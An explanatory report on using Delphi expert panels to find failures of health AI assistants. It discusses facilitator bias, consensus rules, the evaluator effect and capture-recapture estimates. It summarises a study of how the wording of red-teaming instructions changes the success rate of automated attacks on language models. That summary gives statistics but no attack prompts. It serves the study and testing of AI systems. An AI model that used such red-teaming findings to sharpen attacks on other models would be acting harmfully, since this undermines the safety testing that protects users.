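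Hospitals already turn individual failures into checks. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) takes the meetings where doctors review cases that went wrong and adapts them to clinical AI. In one of its five illustrative cases, a system failed to account for a patient's history of blood clots when assessing the risk of a contraceptive. The corrective actions include requiring a review of that history before a refill and flagging high-risk refills for a clinician. The five cases show that reviewers can develop a specific check from a failure, but they don't show that the checks prevent further failures.

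### How a facilitator can lose a failure

The facilitator never votes, but can still decide what the panel finds. The paracetamol report could have disappeared in several ways:

- Merging. Under "forgets what the patient said earlier", the company would have tested whether the assistant could recall the paracetamol. It could, so the report would have looked mistaken.
- Wording. As "doesn't ask about other medicines", it would have sounded like a minor omission, and the panel might have given it a low severity rating.
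- Selective feedback. If the facilitators had returned only the medians, nobody would have seen the advocate's reason, and she might have lowered her own ratings to match the rest.

In trials that Williamson and colleagues cite, showing panellists the ratings of other groups as well as their own changed which items were kept. The order of items could also affect both response rates and ratings, according to another trial they describe, which randomised whether clinical or patient-reported outcomes came first in a questionnaire about cancer surgery.

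The facilitator can also rule suggestions out. In *National priority setting partnership using a Delphi consensus process*, a study that chose research questions about newborn care, participants submitted 37 new questions in the first round, and 22 were judged eligible for the second. There may have been good reasons to exclude the other 15, but in a search for AI failures, the person deciding what to exclude may work for the company that built the model and may prefer a short list of failures.

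A facilitator can limit the damage by keeping a log that links every original comment to the item it became, so an outsider can check what was lost. Varying the order of the items between panellists would also help. The CREDES checklist for Delphi studies, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, includes piloting all the material given to experts and examining how it affects their judgement.

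### How instructions frame what testers find

The best evidence on the wording of instructions comes from red teaming, though the testers were AI systems. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from no definition of harm to detailed definitions.

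They then took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite them to cover three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and used each attack on five models, making 22,500 attempts. A model judge scored the 20,812 results that remained after the researchers removed technical failures.

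| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Name a broad area / a narrower one / a specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

More specific instructions made attacks more successful only for psychological harm, where the most specific instructions worked best. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific. The area of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under attack. Changing the area typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

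The results for examples and definitions are weaker than those for the area and level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so another difference between the texts might explain the gap. The result for definitions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more capable model, first as attacker and then as target.

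A company shouldn't conclude from the study that its panel needs examples, because the study counted successful attacks, not distinct failure modes. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, and a panel that does this might report many instances of one failure and miss the others. Human experts may also react differently from an AI attacker. The finding that wording can change the results does seem relevant, so a company could give half its panel a different version of the open question, and should publish the wording with the results.

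The people who write the instructions also affect which failures testers find. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 19 worked on single prompts rather than longer conversations. Testers who are told to try only single prompts won't find the paracetamol failure, because the medicine and the temperature come up in different messages.

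### Time, money and drop-out

Estimates of how long a panel takes range from about three months to about six. Williamson and colleagues expect each round to stay open for two or three weeks, followed by two or three weeks to analyse the answers and prepare the next round, so three rounds would take 12 to 18 weeks. Homberg considers eight to ten weeks per round realistic, or about six months in total. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives three to four months for a three-round study and says that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. The company may have replaced its model by the time the panel finishes, but it can run the new test cases on the replacement.

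These figures don't include reading transcripts. At five minutes each, 60 transcripts take a panellist five hours. With another hour for the ratings, the twelve panellists work 72 hours in total, which would cost $21,600 at $300 an hour. Reading accounts for $18,000 of that, so the number of transcripts affects the cost far more than an extra round does. The $21,600 doesn't include the facilitators or the replays.

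Fatigue is also a problem. Homberg cites a recommendation that a round take no more than 30 minutes. The company could divide the reading into ten half-hour sittings, but the ratings are harder to shorten. Thirty-one modes with three ratings each require 93 answers, which leaves less than 20 seconds per answer. Long questionnaires also seem to discourage people from responding. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, compared 31 Delphi studies of core outcomes and found that every ten extra items were associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the response rate for the second round of voting. If each of the 93 ratings counts as an item, asking for three ratings instead of one might lower the response rate by about nine percentage points. This is a rough guess, since the studies differed in other ways too.

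In most of those studies, at least 80% of panellists responded in the second round, but response rates ranged from 45% to 100%. On average, patients seem about as likely to respond as professionals. Barrington, Young and Williamson (2021), in *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets*, reviewed 78 core outcome sets and found median response rates of 84% for patients and 85% for professionals in round two, and 91% for both in round three. At those rates, a panel of twelve would have about nine people left by the third round.

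Individual studies can have much higher dropout. In the study of newborn care, 53.9% of parents and former patients dropped out, compared with 13.7% of doctors and researchers. Experts on the Delphi method also drop out of Delphi studies. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, invited 1,072 such experts to help write a reporting guideline. Ninety-one completed the first round, 69 the second and 56 the third.

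Drop-out matters more when the people who leave hold different views from those who stay. Williamson and colleagues suggest that panellists who see they are in a minority may be more likely to leave, which would make the panel look more united than it was. They may also be the ones who made the lone reports. If the advocate had left after round one, nobody would have answered the nurse's objection, and the paracetamol failure might have kept its low plausibility rating. The advocate's report would still have been on the list for testing, because the protocol keeps every report even if its author leaves.

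## When experts converge, are they closer to the truth?

In the chemotherapy example, the panel's ratings moved towards the patient advocate's, which was right. The case for feedback rests on the assumption that this usually happens. Panellists who know little about a question should be less sure of their answers, so they should move further than the well informed once they see the panel's median and reasons. The answers should then gather around those of the people who know most, so a narrower spread would mean a better answer.

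Convergence looks the same when this assumption is false. Suppose six panellists estimate some quantity at 110 and four estimate it at 200, for a mean of 146. The six keep their answer and the four move to the mean. The new mean is about 124, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 90 to 36. The panel's error has fallen from 46 to 24 if the true value is 100, but has risen from 54 to 76 if it is 200. A facilitator who sees only the answers can't tell which has happened.

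### The RAND experiments

Researchers can test whether experts who converge are closer to the truth by using questions with known answers, as Dalkey did at RAND in 1968. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions, such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students were unlikely to know the answers but could make an informed guess. Between rounds, they saw the median and quartiles of their group's previous answers.

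The first answers to a question often differed by a factor of 10,000, but they converged in the second round. Of 220 medians, 89 became more accurate, 51 became less accurate and 80 stayed the same, so 64% of the changes were improvements. None of the eleven groups in this comparison had more medians get worse than get better. But the gain in accuracy was small compared with the amount of convergence.

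Dalkey explained part of the gain by dividing each group into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. If the swingers move towards the group's mean, the mean moves towards the holdouts, and so usually towards the truth. This happens in the example above if the true value is 100.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. If the holdouts start out closer to the truth than the group, and the swingers only move towards the group's mean, the group can't become more accurate than the holdouts. Yet the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases in the first round and 125 in the second. Something besides the group's average must have moved some of the swingers towards the truth.

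Dalkey found that students changed their answers more when they were further from the group's median. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed theirs more, although nobody had told them what it was. He suspected that the second round brought out information the students had but hadn't yet used. However, distance from the median had a much stronger effect than distance from the true answer.

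Dalkey also found that agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy after feedback than before it. In the first round, the average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread of the answers, so a group that agreed was more likely to be right, although the spread was a weak guide to the error on any single question (the correlation was 0.26). In the second round, groups with the same spread had larger errors than in the first. He concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". If a group was already very accurate, the second round made its answer worse on average.

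This suggests that a company running a panel should keep the first-round ratings and report them next to the final ones. Nine panellists independently rating a failure as severe is better evidence than nine doing so after seeing a median of 8. Dalkey proposed weakening the feedback instead, by telling each person only where their answer ranked within the group, so that they would have no median to aim for.

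### Delphi compared with averages and meetings

Later researchers compared Delphi panels with two simpler ways of using several experts, averaging their separate answers and holding a meeting. In Rowe and Wright's count, Delphi was more accurate than a plain average in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two, while another study favoured Delphi for some tasks and meetings for others.

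The twelve-to-two tally makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only five of the twelve studies reported significant gains over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance. In the remaining two, it was better only under certain conditions. The tally also gives small studies the same weight as large ones. Rowe and Wright concede that the researchers ran Delphi so differently that a harsh critic might say they had tested different techniques.

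Jolson and Rossow asked panels of computing staff and naval personnel almanac questions. The panels became more accurate over successive rounds when the questions concerned their own field, but less accurate when they didn't. Feedback seems to help when panelists have some knowledge to share, but if everyone is guessing, they may agree on an answer without it being any more than a guess.

The tally also doesn't show that the feedback caused the gains, since panellists might improve just by thinking about a question twice. Some experiments tested this with control groups who answered again without seeing anyone else's answers. Rowe and Wright report that in these comparisons feedback was either superfluous or harmful. They point out that the feedback was usually just a median or mean, which shows a panellist that others disagree but not why.

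RAND's evidence on meetings agrees with the tally but is weak. In one of Dalkey's experiments, ten graduate students answered half the questions by questionnaire and half in face-to-face groups of five. The questionnaire medians were more accurate on 13 questions and the groups' answers on 7, but the difference isn't statistically significant. In another, students answered alone, saw the medians, answered again and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The discussion improved nine medians and worsened eight.

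All of these studies measured the accuracy of estimates, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a panel would notice a failure.

### Whether reasons help

If medians alone mainly show people where the majority is, written reasons should improve accuracy more. Rowe and Wright tested this in 1996 with three groups of panellists. One group answered again without feedback, one saw the panel's means and medians, and one saw other people's reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members were less likely than the others to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. Panellists in the other two groups made larger changes that tended not to bring them closer to it.

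Dalkey had found no such benefit. In his experiment, students whose second-round answers fell outside the middle half of their group's first answers had to explain them, and everyone in the group then saw a summary of the explanations along with the new median. This group improved no more than a control group that saw only the statistics. In an earlier experiment that also used reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

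There are two plausible explanations for the conflict. Dalkey's students were guessing at things like the number of telephones in Africa, so their reasons may not have been worth reading. They also still saw the median, which may have influenced them more than the reasons did, whereas Rowe and Wright removed the averages. An experiment by Meijering and Tobi gives the second explanation a little support. Panellists who saw reasons without statistics changed their answers about as much as those who saw both, but they agreed less at the end.

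Panellists' reasons should be more useful for AI failures than for almanac questions, because the rest of the panel can often check them. When the advocate writes that the patient had taken paracetamol two hours earlier, anyone on the panel can find that line in the transcript. This is an inference from how the task works, not a result from a trial on AI data.

### How feedback changes what a panel keeps

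Most health panels have no true answer to converge on, but researchers can still randomise the feedback and measure how it affects agreement. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) did this within three studies, reported in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*. In two of the studies, panels chose core outcome sets for colorectal cancer surgery and for breast reconstruction. In the third, the panel chose the minimum information to give patients about surgery for oesophageal cancer.

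Patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either the ratings of their own group or the ratings of both groups, shown separately. The researchers analysed second-round ratings from 675 people. Whichever feedback they saw, these people changed about half of their ratings, and by similar amounts, though the professionals in the oesophageal study changed over three-quarters. But patients and professionals who had seen each other's ratings agreed more often about which items to keep or drop, and the spread of their ratings narrowed more.

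| Study | Patients and professionals agree, own group's ratings shown | Patients and professionals agree, both groups' ratings shown | Fall in standard deviation, own / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal surgery | 65% | 74% | 0.34 / 0.51 |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% | −0.04 / 0.05 |
| Oesophageal surgery | 65% | 78% | 0.19 / 0.45 |

The feedback also affected which items made the final lists. Depending on the study and group, 3% to 22% of items were kept under one kind of feedback but not the other. For example, patients in the colorectal study initially gave passing blood a mean rating of 7, while professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only other patients' ratings considered it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' ratings. An item needed at least 70% to stay on the list, so the feedback alone could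 determine whether patients kept the symptom.

Brookes and colleagues say that accuracy can't be assessed because a core set has no correct version. The patients who changed their minds may have learned from the professionals or deferred to them. But deference doesn't explain all the results. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' ratings became less likely to call it essential than those who didn't. A later randomised study by MacLennan and colleagues did not reproduce the effects of showing both groups' ratings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

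The best evidence of conformity comes from an experiment by Barrios and colleagues, as reported in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025). Panellists were more likely to move towards the group if the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. Below that level, there were signs that some deliberately moved against the group, perhaps to influence the result. Schifano and Niederberger know of no other study of how disclosing the level of agreement affects panellists, so 75% may not be a general tipping point.

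They also draw on research into ordinary surveys to list ways panellists might save themselves effort. People may choose the middle of the scale, read only the first few arguments in the feedback, or agree with the majority so that the study will end, and any of these could look like convergence.

### One expert against eleven

Feedback is most dangerous when only one person has noticed a failure. Suppose twelve experts rate a failure's severity from 1 to 9. Eleven rate it 2, and the twelfth, who has seen it harm someone, correctly rates it 8. The facilitator reports the median, and in each later round the twelfth expert moves halfway towards it while the others keep their ratings.

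| Round | Lone expert's rating | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.66 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.83 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.125 | 0.41 | 5.875 |

The standard deviation halves in each round, so by the usual measure the panel is making excellent progress. Meanwhile, the mean moves further from the truth. More generally, if the lone expert starts at x, the median is m, and the expert closes a fraction λ of the gap each time, the rating after k rounds of feedback is:

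m + (1 − λ)ᵏ(x − m)

As k grows, this approaches m regardless of the true severity. Only a reason that persuades the other panellists can move the result in the other direction.

The median and both quartiles are 2 from the start, so the interquartile range is zero. A report that gave only these statistics would make the panel look unanimous, even though one expert disagrees. That expert may also be under strong pressure to conform, because the other eleven of the twelve (92%) agree.

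This is the opposite of Dalkey's model, where the people who hold out tend to know more. That is a reasonable assumption for common questions, where someone far from the median has probably made a mistake. But most of the panel has never come across a rare failure, so the eleven may be confident because they have no experience that would make them doubt their answer. The example assumes that the lone expert is right. If the lone expert were wrong, the table would be the same except that the errors would shrink, and no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the lone expert was right.

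### How much agreement counts as consensus

Many panels use a consensus rule to decide which items to keep. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 health studies that aimed at consensus. The required level of agreement ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. The most common thresholds were 70%, 80% and 75%, in that order. They excluded another 194 studies because the published accounts didn't make clear how the researchers had defined consensus or whether they had run a Delphi study.

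The percentage of experts who agree means little without the scale. In 45% of the studies, researchers combined answers on adjacent points, so that on a five-point scale both 4 and 5 might count as agreement. In 14%, only answers on the same point counted. Lange and colleagues compared scales of three, five and nine points with a 75% threshold, and found the most consensus on the nine-point scale and the least on the five-point one, partly because the definition of agreement covered a different number of points on each scale. Researchers can therefore get more consensus by changing the questionnaire, even if the experts' opinions stay the same.

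On a small panel, different percentage thresholds can require the same number of people to agree. With twelve panellists, 70% and 75% both require nine, and 80% requires ten, so one person can decide whether an item is kept.

Suppose the company in the health-assistant example had used a rule like this, keeping only failure modes that at least 75% of the panel rated 7 or higher for severity, and that 11 of the 31 met this standard, none of them lone reports. Like a rule that requires two reporters, this one would have removed all 14 lone reports, including six real failures. It would also have removed at least two of the 13 confirmed failures that several people had reported, because only 11 failure modes were kept. In total, the company would have lost at least eight of the 19 real failures.

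The timing of the rule matters too. The paracetamol failure had a median severity of 6 after the second round, so at most half the panel rated it 7 or higher. If the company had applied the rule then, it would have dropped the failure one round before the advocate explained why patients forget the instruction about taking their temperature.

A consensus rule makes more sense for a core outcome set, since doctors won't use a set that they don't accept.

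### Keeping disagreement in the results

Defenders of the Delphi method can reply that the rounds don't cause these problems. A facilitator can stop once answers are stable, as Rowe and Wright recommend, and report a split if eleven panellists settle on 2 and one on 8. Extra rounds may not improve the estimate. In one study Rowe and Wright cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth and then levelled off.

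A stability check protects a lone expert only if the facilitator applies it to each person's rating. The health-assistant company treats a rating as stable if the panel's average moves by no more than 0.5 points. In the example of one expert against eleven, the only person who understood the problem lowered her rating by three points between the first two rounds. That moved the average by only 0.25, so the company would call the rating stable. A better rule would flag any panellist who moves a long way towards the majority, so that the facilitator could ask why. If she says she found a mistake in her reasoning, the move is informative, but if she says everyone else seemed sure, the facilitator should probably use her first rating.

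Asking outliers for their reasons is the classical safeguard, and it would work at first here. Both quartiles are 2, so the expert who answered 8 would have to explain her rating. But the median would reach 8 only if she persuaded six of the other eleven experts to rate the failure 8. If she persuaded five, the median would be 5, a rating that nobody gave.

Rowe and Wright tentatively suggest collecting reasons from everyone, since people may give the same answer for different reasons. This would help with rare failures. One of the eleven might have rated the paracetamol failure 2 because she thought patients followed the temperature instructions, and another because he hadn't noticed the paracetamol. The panel can discuss her argument, but he missed the problem, so his rating shouldn't count as evidence against it.

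The surest protection is still the protocol's rule of keeping every report until the company has tested it. But testing can't settle every dispute, because some experts disagree about principles. Psychiatrists, for example, may disagree about what a good reply to a patient looks like.

Some panels look for disagreement. Murray Turoff, an American information scientist, designed the policy Delphi for questions on which informed people hold opposing views. The panel aims to bring out the strongest arguments on each side for whoever has to make the decision. The rounds are still anonymous and panellists still respond to each other's reasons, but a final split is a valid result. Schifano and Niederberger found the policy Delphi in only a few of their 287 studies, which is unsurprising, since they had selected studies that aimed for consensus.

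The policy Delphi seems a better model for a failure search than the forecasting version. A facilitator could ask the panel for the strongest arguments for and against a reported failure being real, and give both to the person who designs the test. In the paracetamol example, the nurse objected that patients take their temperature first, so the company would know to include some conversations in which the patient had done so. However, Turoff had policy questions in mind, and using the policy Delphi doesn't by itself ensure that anyone notices a failure.

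### A panel of 272 experts on AI risk

The largest recent example from AI is a study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. The panel estimated known risks from an existing classification and had no open round to look for new ones.

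Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

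Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings, the written comments, and summaries of those comments. In the example Saeri and colleagues published, a language model had written the summary, but panellists could also open the full list of comments. This feedback was more detailed than in most of the experiments above. If eleven people gave a rating of 2 and one gave an 8, for example, a histogram would show the 8, but a median and quartiles would not.

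The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

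Nobody can yet check these probabilities. A headline on the project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as if the panel had measured it. Saeri and colleagues are more careful in the paper and describe the figures as summaries of expert belief. They also note that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Another round of feedback wouldn't remove a bias that most of the panel shares.

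The study can't show whether feedback brought the experts closer together either, because its results section gives one set of ratings and doesn't compare the rounds. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to make the comparison. They would need to account for later questionnaires being pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved the experts time but meant that someone who did nothing counted as having kept their opinion.

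The experts didn't agree about everything. When they each chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. On severity, they differed most over the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could resolve the disagreements about who is vulnerable, which are largely factual, but not those about responsibility, which are largely about values.

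For vulnerability and responsibility, they counted an item as a consensus if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than a set share were exactly on it. The paper gives that share as 60% in one place and 50% in another. By this rule, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the items whose median was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference may come from the rule itself. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, more than half of the panel must have answered 5, so the 50% requirement is met automatically, which isn't true for a median of 3.

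The experts' written comments revealed a fault in the questionnaire that the ratings alone did not show. One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might themselves be harmed and have rights. It received low severity ratings, but the comments showed that experts had struggled to rate it because the scale described only harms to people, institutions and the environment. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to apply the scale. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that it was unimportant.

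## How different do the experts need to be?

Feedback rounds can only spread what at least one panellist has noticed. If nobody on the health-assistant panel had known that paracetamol can hide a fever, a fourth or fifth round wouldn't have helped. The choice of experts therefore limits what a panel can find, however well the facilitator runs it.

The homogeneity assumption is a common simplification that all experts are equally likely to notice a given failure, that they make mistakes independently, and that there is a single right answer for them to approach. Research on usability (how easily people can use a piece of software) gives good reason to doubt the first two claims. The third is also in question, because psychiatrists who rated the same AI responses couldn't agree on what a good response was.

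### What ten experts find together

Suppose each expert notices a given failure with probability q, whatever the others notice. As with repeated tests, the share of failures that at least one of n experts finds is, on average:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If ten experts each notice 20% of the failures, together they find about 89% if they notice failures independently of one another, but only 20% if they all notice the same ones.

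The formula also overestimates how many failures a panel will find when some are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the failures are fairly obvious and each expert notices 38% of them, while the other half are obscure and each expert notices 2%. One expert still finds 20% of all failures on average. Ten experts together find about 59%, but that includes 99% of the obvious failures and only 18% of the obscure ones, which are probably the ones the company wanted a panel to find.

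*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this curve to 13 datasets from 11 studies of software interfaces. In five of the studies, researchers watched people use the software, and in the other six, evaluators inspected it for breaches of established design principles. The curve fitted most of the data closely, but the estimated share of problems that one person found varied from 12% to 58%, with a mean of 31%. Five people would find about 84% of the problems at the average rate, but only 47% at the lowest.

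Nielsen and Landauer had to estimate the total number of problems from the same data they used to fit the curve, so the curve levels off at the number that people like these evaluators can find. If the evaluators all miss the same kind of problem, the curve may fit just as well but level off below the true total. A close fit therefore doesn't show that they found nearly everything.

This may have happened with an automated telephone banking service, which three groups inspected.

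| Evaluators | Share of problems one person found | Number of problems at which the fitted curve levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 31 people without usability expertise | 22% | 12 |
| 19 usability specialists | 41% | 16 |
| 14 specialists in both usability and this kind of interface | 60% | 16 |

By these estimates, adding more non-specialists would never have uncovered the last four problems. The estimates are rough, and Nielsen and Landauer thought the model's totals were usually slightly too low. Still, the difference in individual skill is large. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) called people with both kinds of knowledge "double experts" and found that they did best. On a health-assistant panel, a double expert might be an oncology nurse who also knows how chatbots tend to fail.

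Skill also varies within a group. When the same evaluators took part in two studies, the number of problems they found in one correlated at 0.57 with the number they found in the other, so some people were fairly consistently better at finding problems than others.

### How little experts' lists overlap

People who evaluate the same interface by the same method often report very different problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies of three common methods, found that the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Hertzum and Jacobsen blamed vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. A facilitator could presumably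 make all of these clearer, but they thought nobody could eliminate the effect completely, and that the simplest way to cope was to use several evaluators.

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse recordings of the same four test sessions. The evaluators reported 93 problems in total. All four reported 20% of these, while 46% were reported by only one evaluator. A rule that kept only problems reported by at least two evaluators would have discarded about 43 of the 93.

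These two percentages also show that some problems were much easier to find than others. If all the problems had been equally easy to find and the evaluators had missed them independently, then with 46% having one reporter, only about 2% would have had four. The real figure was ten times that. Some problems must have been obvious to everybody and many others visible to hardly anyone, as in the example above.

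The evaluators then each chose the ten most severe problems from the full list of 93. No problem was on all four lists. Eleven problems were on more than one list, and four of these had originally been found by only one or two evaluators. Some evaluators may have recognised a serious problem only when they saw it in someone else's report. That would support using feedback, although the study had no feedback rounds and its data are about usability rather than AI.

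How much two lists of problems overlap depends partly on who compares them. Hornbæk and Frøkjær studied 50 novice evaluators who ran usability tests and then decided, alone and in teams, which problems were the same. Ten specialists in human–computer interaction made the same comparison. Agreement between the evaluators was about 40%. The evaluators, the teams and the specialists found similar amounts of overlap, but they fundamentally disagreed about which problems matched. Hornbæk and Frøkjær don't assume that a correct matching exists.

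The facilitators of an AI panel face the same difficulty when they merge reports. Under the health-assistant protocol, facilitators merge two reports only if a single test could confirm both, so an outsider can at least check the merges against that rule.

### Estimating what everyone missed

The overlap between experts' findings can also help estimate how many failures nobody found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

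Software engineers apply the same reasoning to faults. Suppose one expert finds 12 failures, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's 12. If she also found half of all the failures there are, then her 10 imply a total of 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two experts have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different failures, which leaves about four of an estimated 20 unseen. Nielsen and Landauer's model gives almost the same total, 20.2.

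The second expert may find a larger share of the failures the first expert found than of the rest, because a failure that one expert finds is often easy for others to find. Suppose a dataset has 40 failures. Ten are obvious, and each expert has a 90% chance of noticing each of them. The other 30 are obscure, with a 10% chance each. On average, each expert finds 12 failures (9 obvious and 3 obscure), and about 8.4 are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimated total of 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17. Together the experts have found about 16, so they would think they had found nearly all the failures when they had missed more than half.

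A complete blind spot has the same effect. If the dataset in the first example had 20 more failures that neither expert could recognise, their lists wouldn't change, and the estimate would still be 20.

Other errors can make the estimate too high. If a cardiologist finds 12 failures and a psychiatrist finds 10, with only one in common, the formula gives 120, but perhaps they were just looking for different things. False reports also inflate the total, since two experts are unlikely to make the same one, so a company should count only the failures it has confirmed. And the estimate is sensitive to the facilitators' decisions about which reports match:

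| Failures the facilitators count as shared | Different failures seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 |

In a Delphi study, the calculation has to use the answers from the open first round. Once panellists have read each other's reports, a failure may be on two lists only because one expert learned of it from the other.

Researchers have tested capture-recapture on software inspections, in which several people read the same document and list its faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models* found that with fewer than four inspectors, every version of the method was too inaccurate and substantially underestimated the number of faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed low estimates to inspections that didn't fully meet the method's assumptions.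 They proposed a correction based on past experience, which improved the estimates in their experiment.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommended a version of the method that allows some faults to be easier to find than others. In its simplest form, this version estimates the total number of faults by taking the number found by k inspectors and adding (k − 1)/k times the number of lone reports, which are faults that only one inspector found. The four usability evaluators found 93 problems, with about 43 lone reports, so the estimated total is about 125. Lone reports therefore suggest that there are more faults to find, and a company that deletes them also loses this information. The review noted that the method still needed to be tried in practice.

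If the estimate for experts in the same field is well above the number of failures they have found, the company has good reason to keep looking. An estimate close to that number is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

### The size and mix of the panel

Rowe and Wright recommend a panel of 5 to 20 experts, but they say there is no firm rule and the evidence is thin. They cite only two Delphi experiments on size, one comparing panels of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people and the other panels of 3, 7 and 11. Neither found a clear difference in accuracy. Their other considerations are that larger panels cost more and that a smaller panel may be better if the feedback is detailed, because each person has less to read.

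One reason why size might matter little for accuracy is that experts tend to make the same errors. Suppose that experts' errors all have the same spread, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The typical error of the panel's average, as a fraction of one expert's typical error, is:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the experts' errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), increasing the panel from 5 to 20 people halves its typical error. If ρ is 0.3, the same increase cuts the error by only about 13%, and even a very large panel can't reduce it below about 55% of a single expert's.

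Extra experts are more useful when the task is to find failures. If each expert has a 5% chance of noticing a failure, five independent experts have about a 23% chance of finding it between them, and twenty have about a 64% chance. Nielsen and Landauer weighed such gains against the cost of each evaluator and estimated that up to 16 would be worth paying for on a medium-large software project, although the first four gave the best return. These figures depend on what usability work cost and saved in the early 1990s, so an AI company would need to redo the calculation.

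Rowe and Wright also want the panel's combined knowledge to cover the whole problem, which means recruiting from several specialities. To see how much this could matter, suppose half of a health chatbot's failures are clinical and half are practical, such as advice that patients can't follow at home. Each clinician notices 30% of the clinical failures and none of the practical ones, and each patient does the reverse.

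| Panel of ten | Clinical failures found | Practical failures found | All failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clinicians | 97% | 0% | 49% |
| 8 clinicians, 2 patients | 94% | 51% | 73% |
| 5 clinicians, 5 patients | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Replacing two of the ten clinicians with patients lowers the panel's detection rate by 3 percentage points for clinical failures and raises it by 51 for practical ones. The gain would be smaller in reality, because clinicians would notice some practical failures too. But the example supports Homberg's advice to include at least two people from every relevant group.

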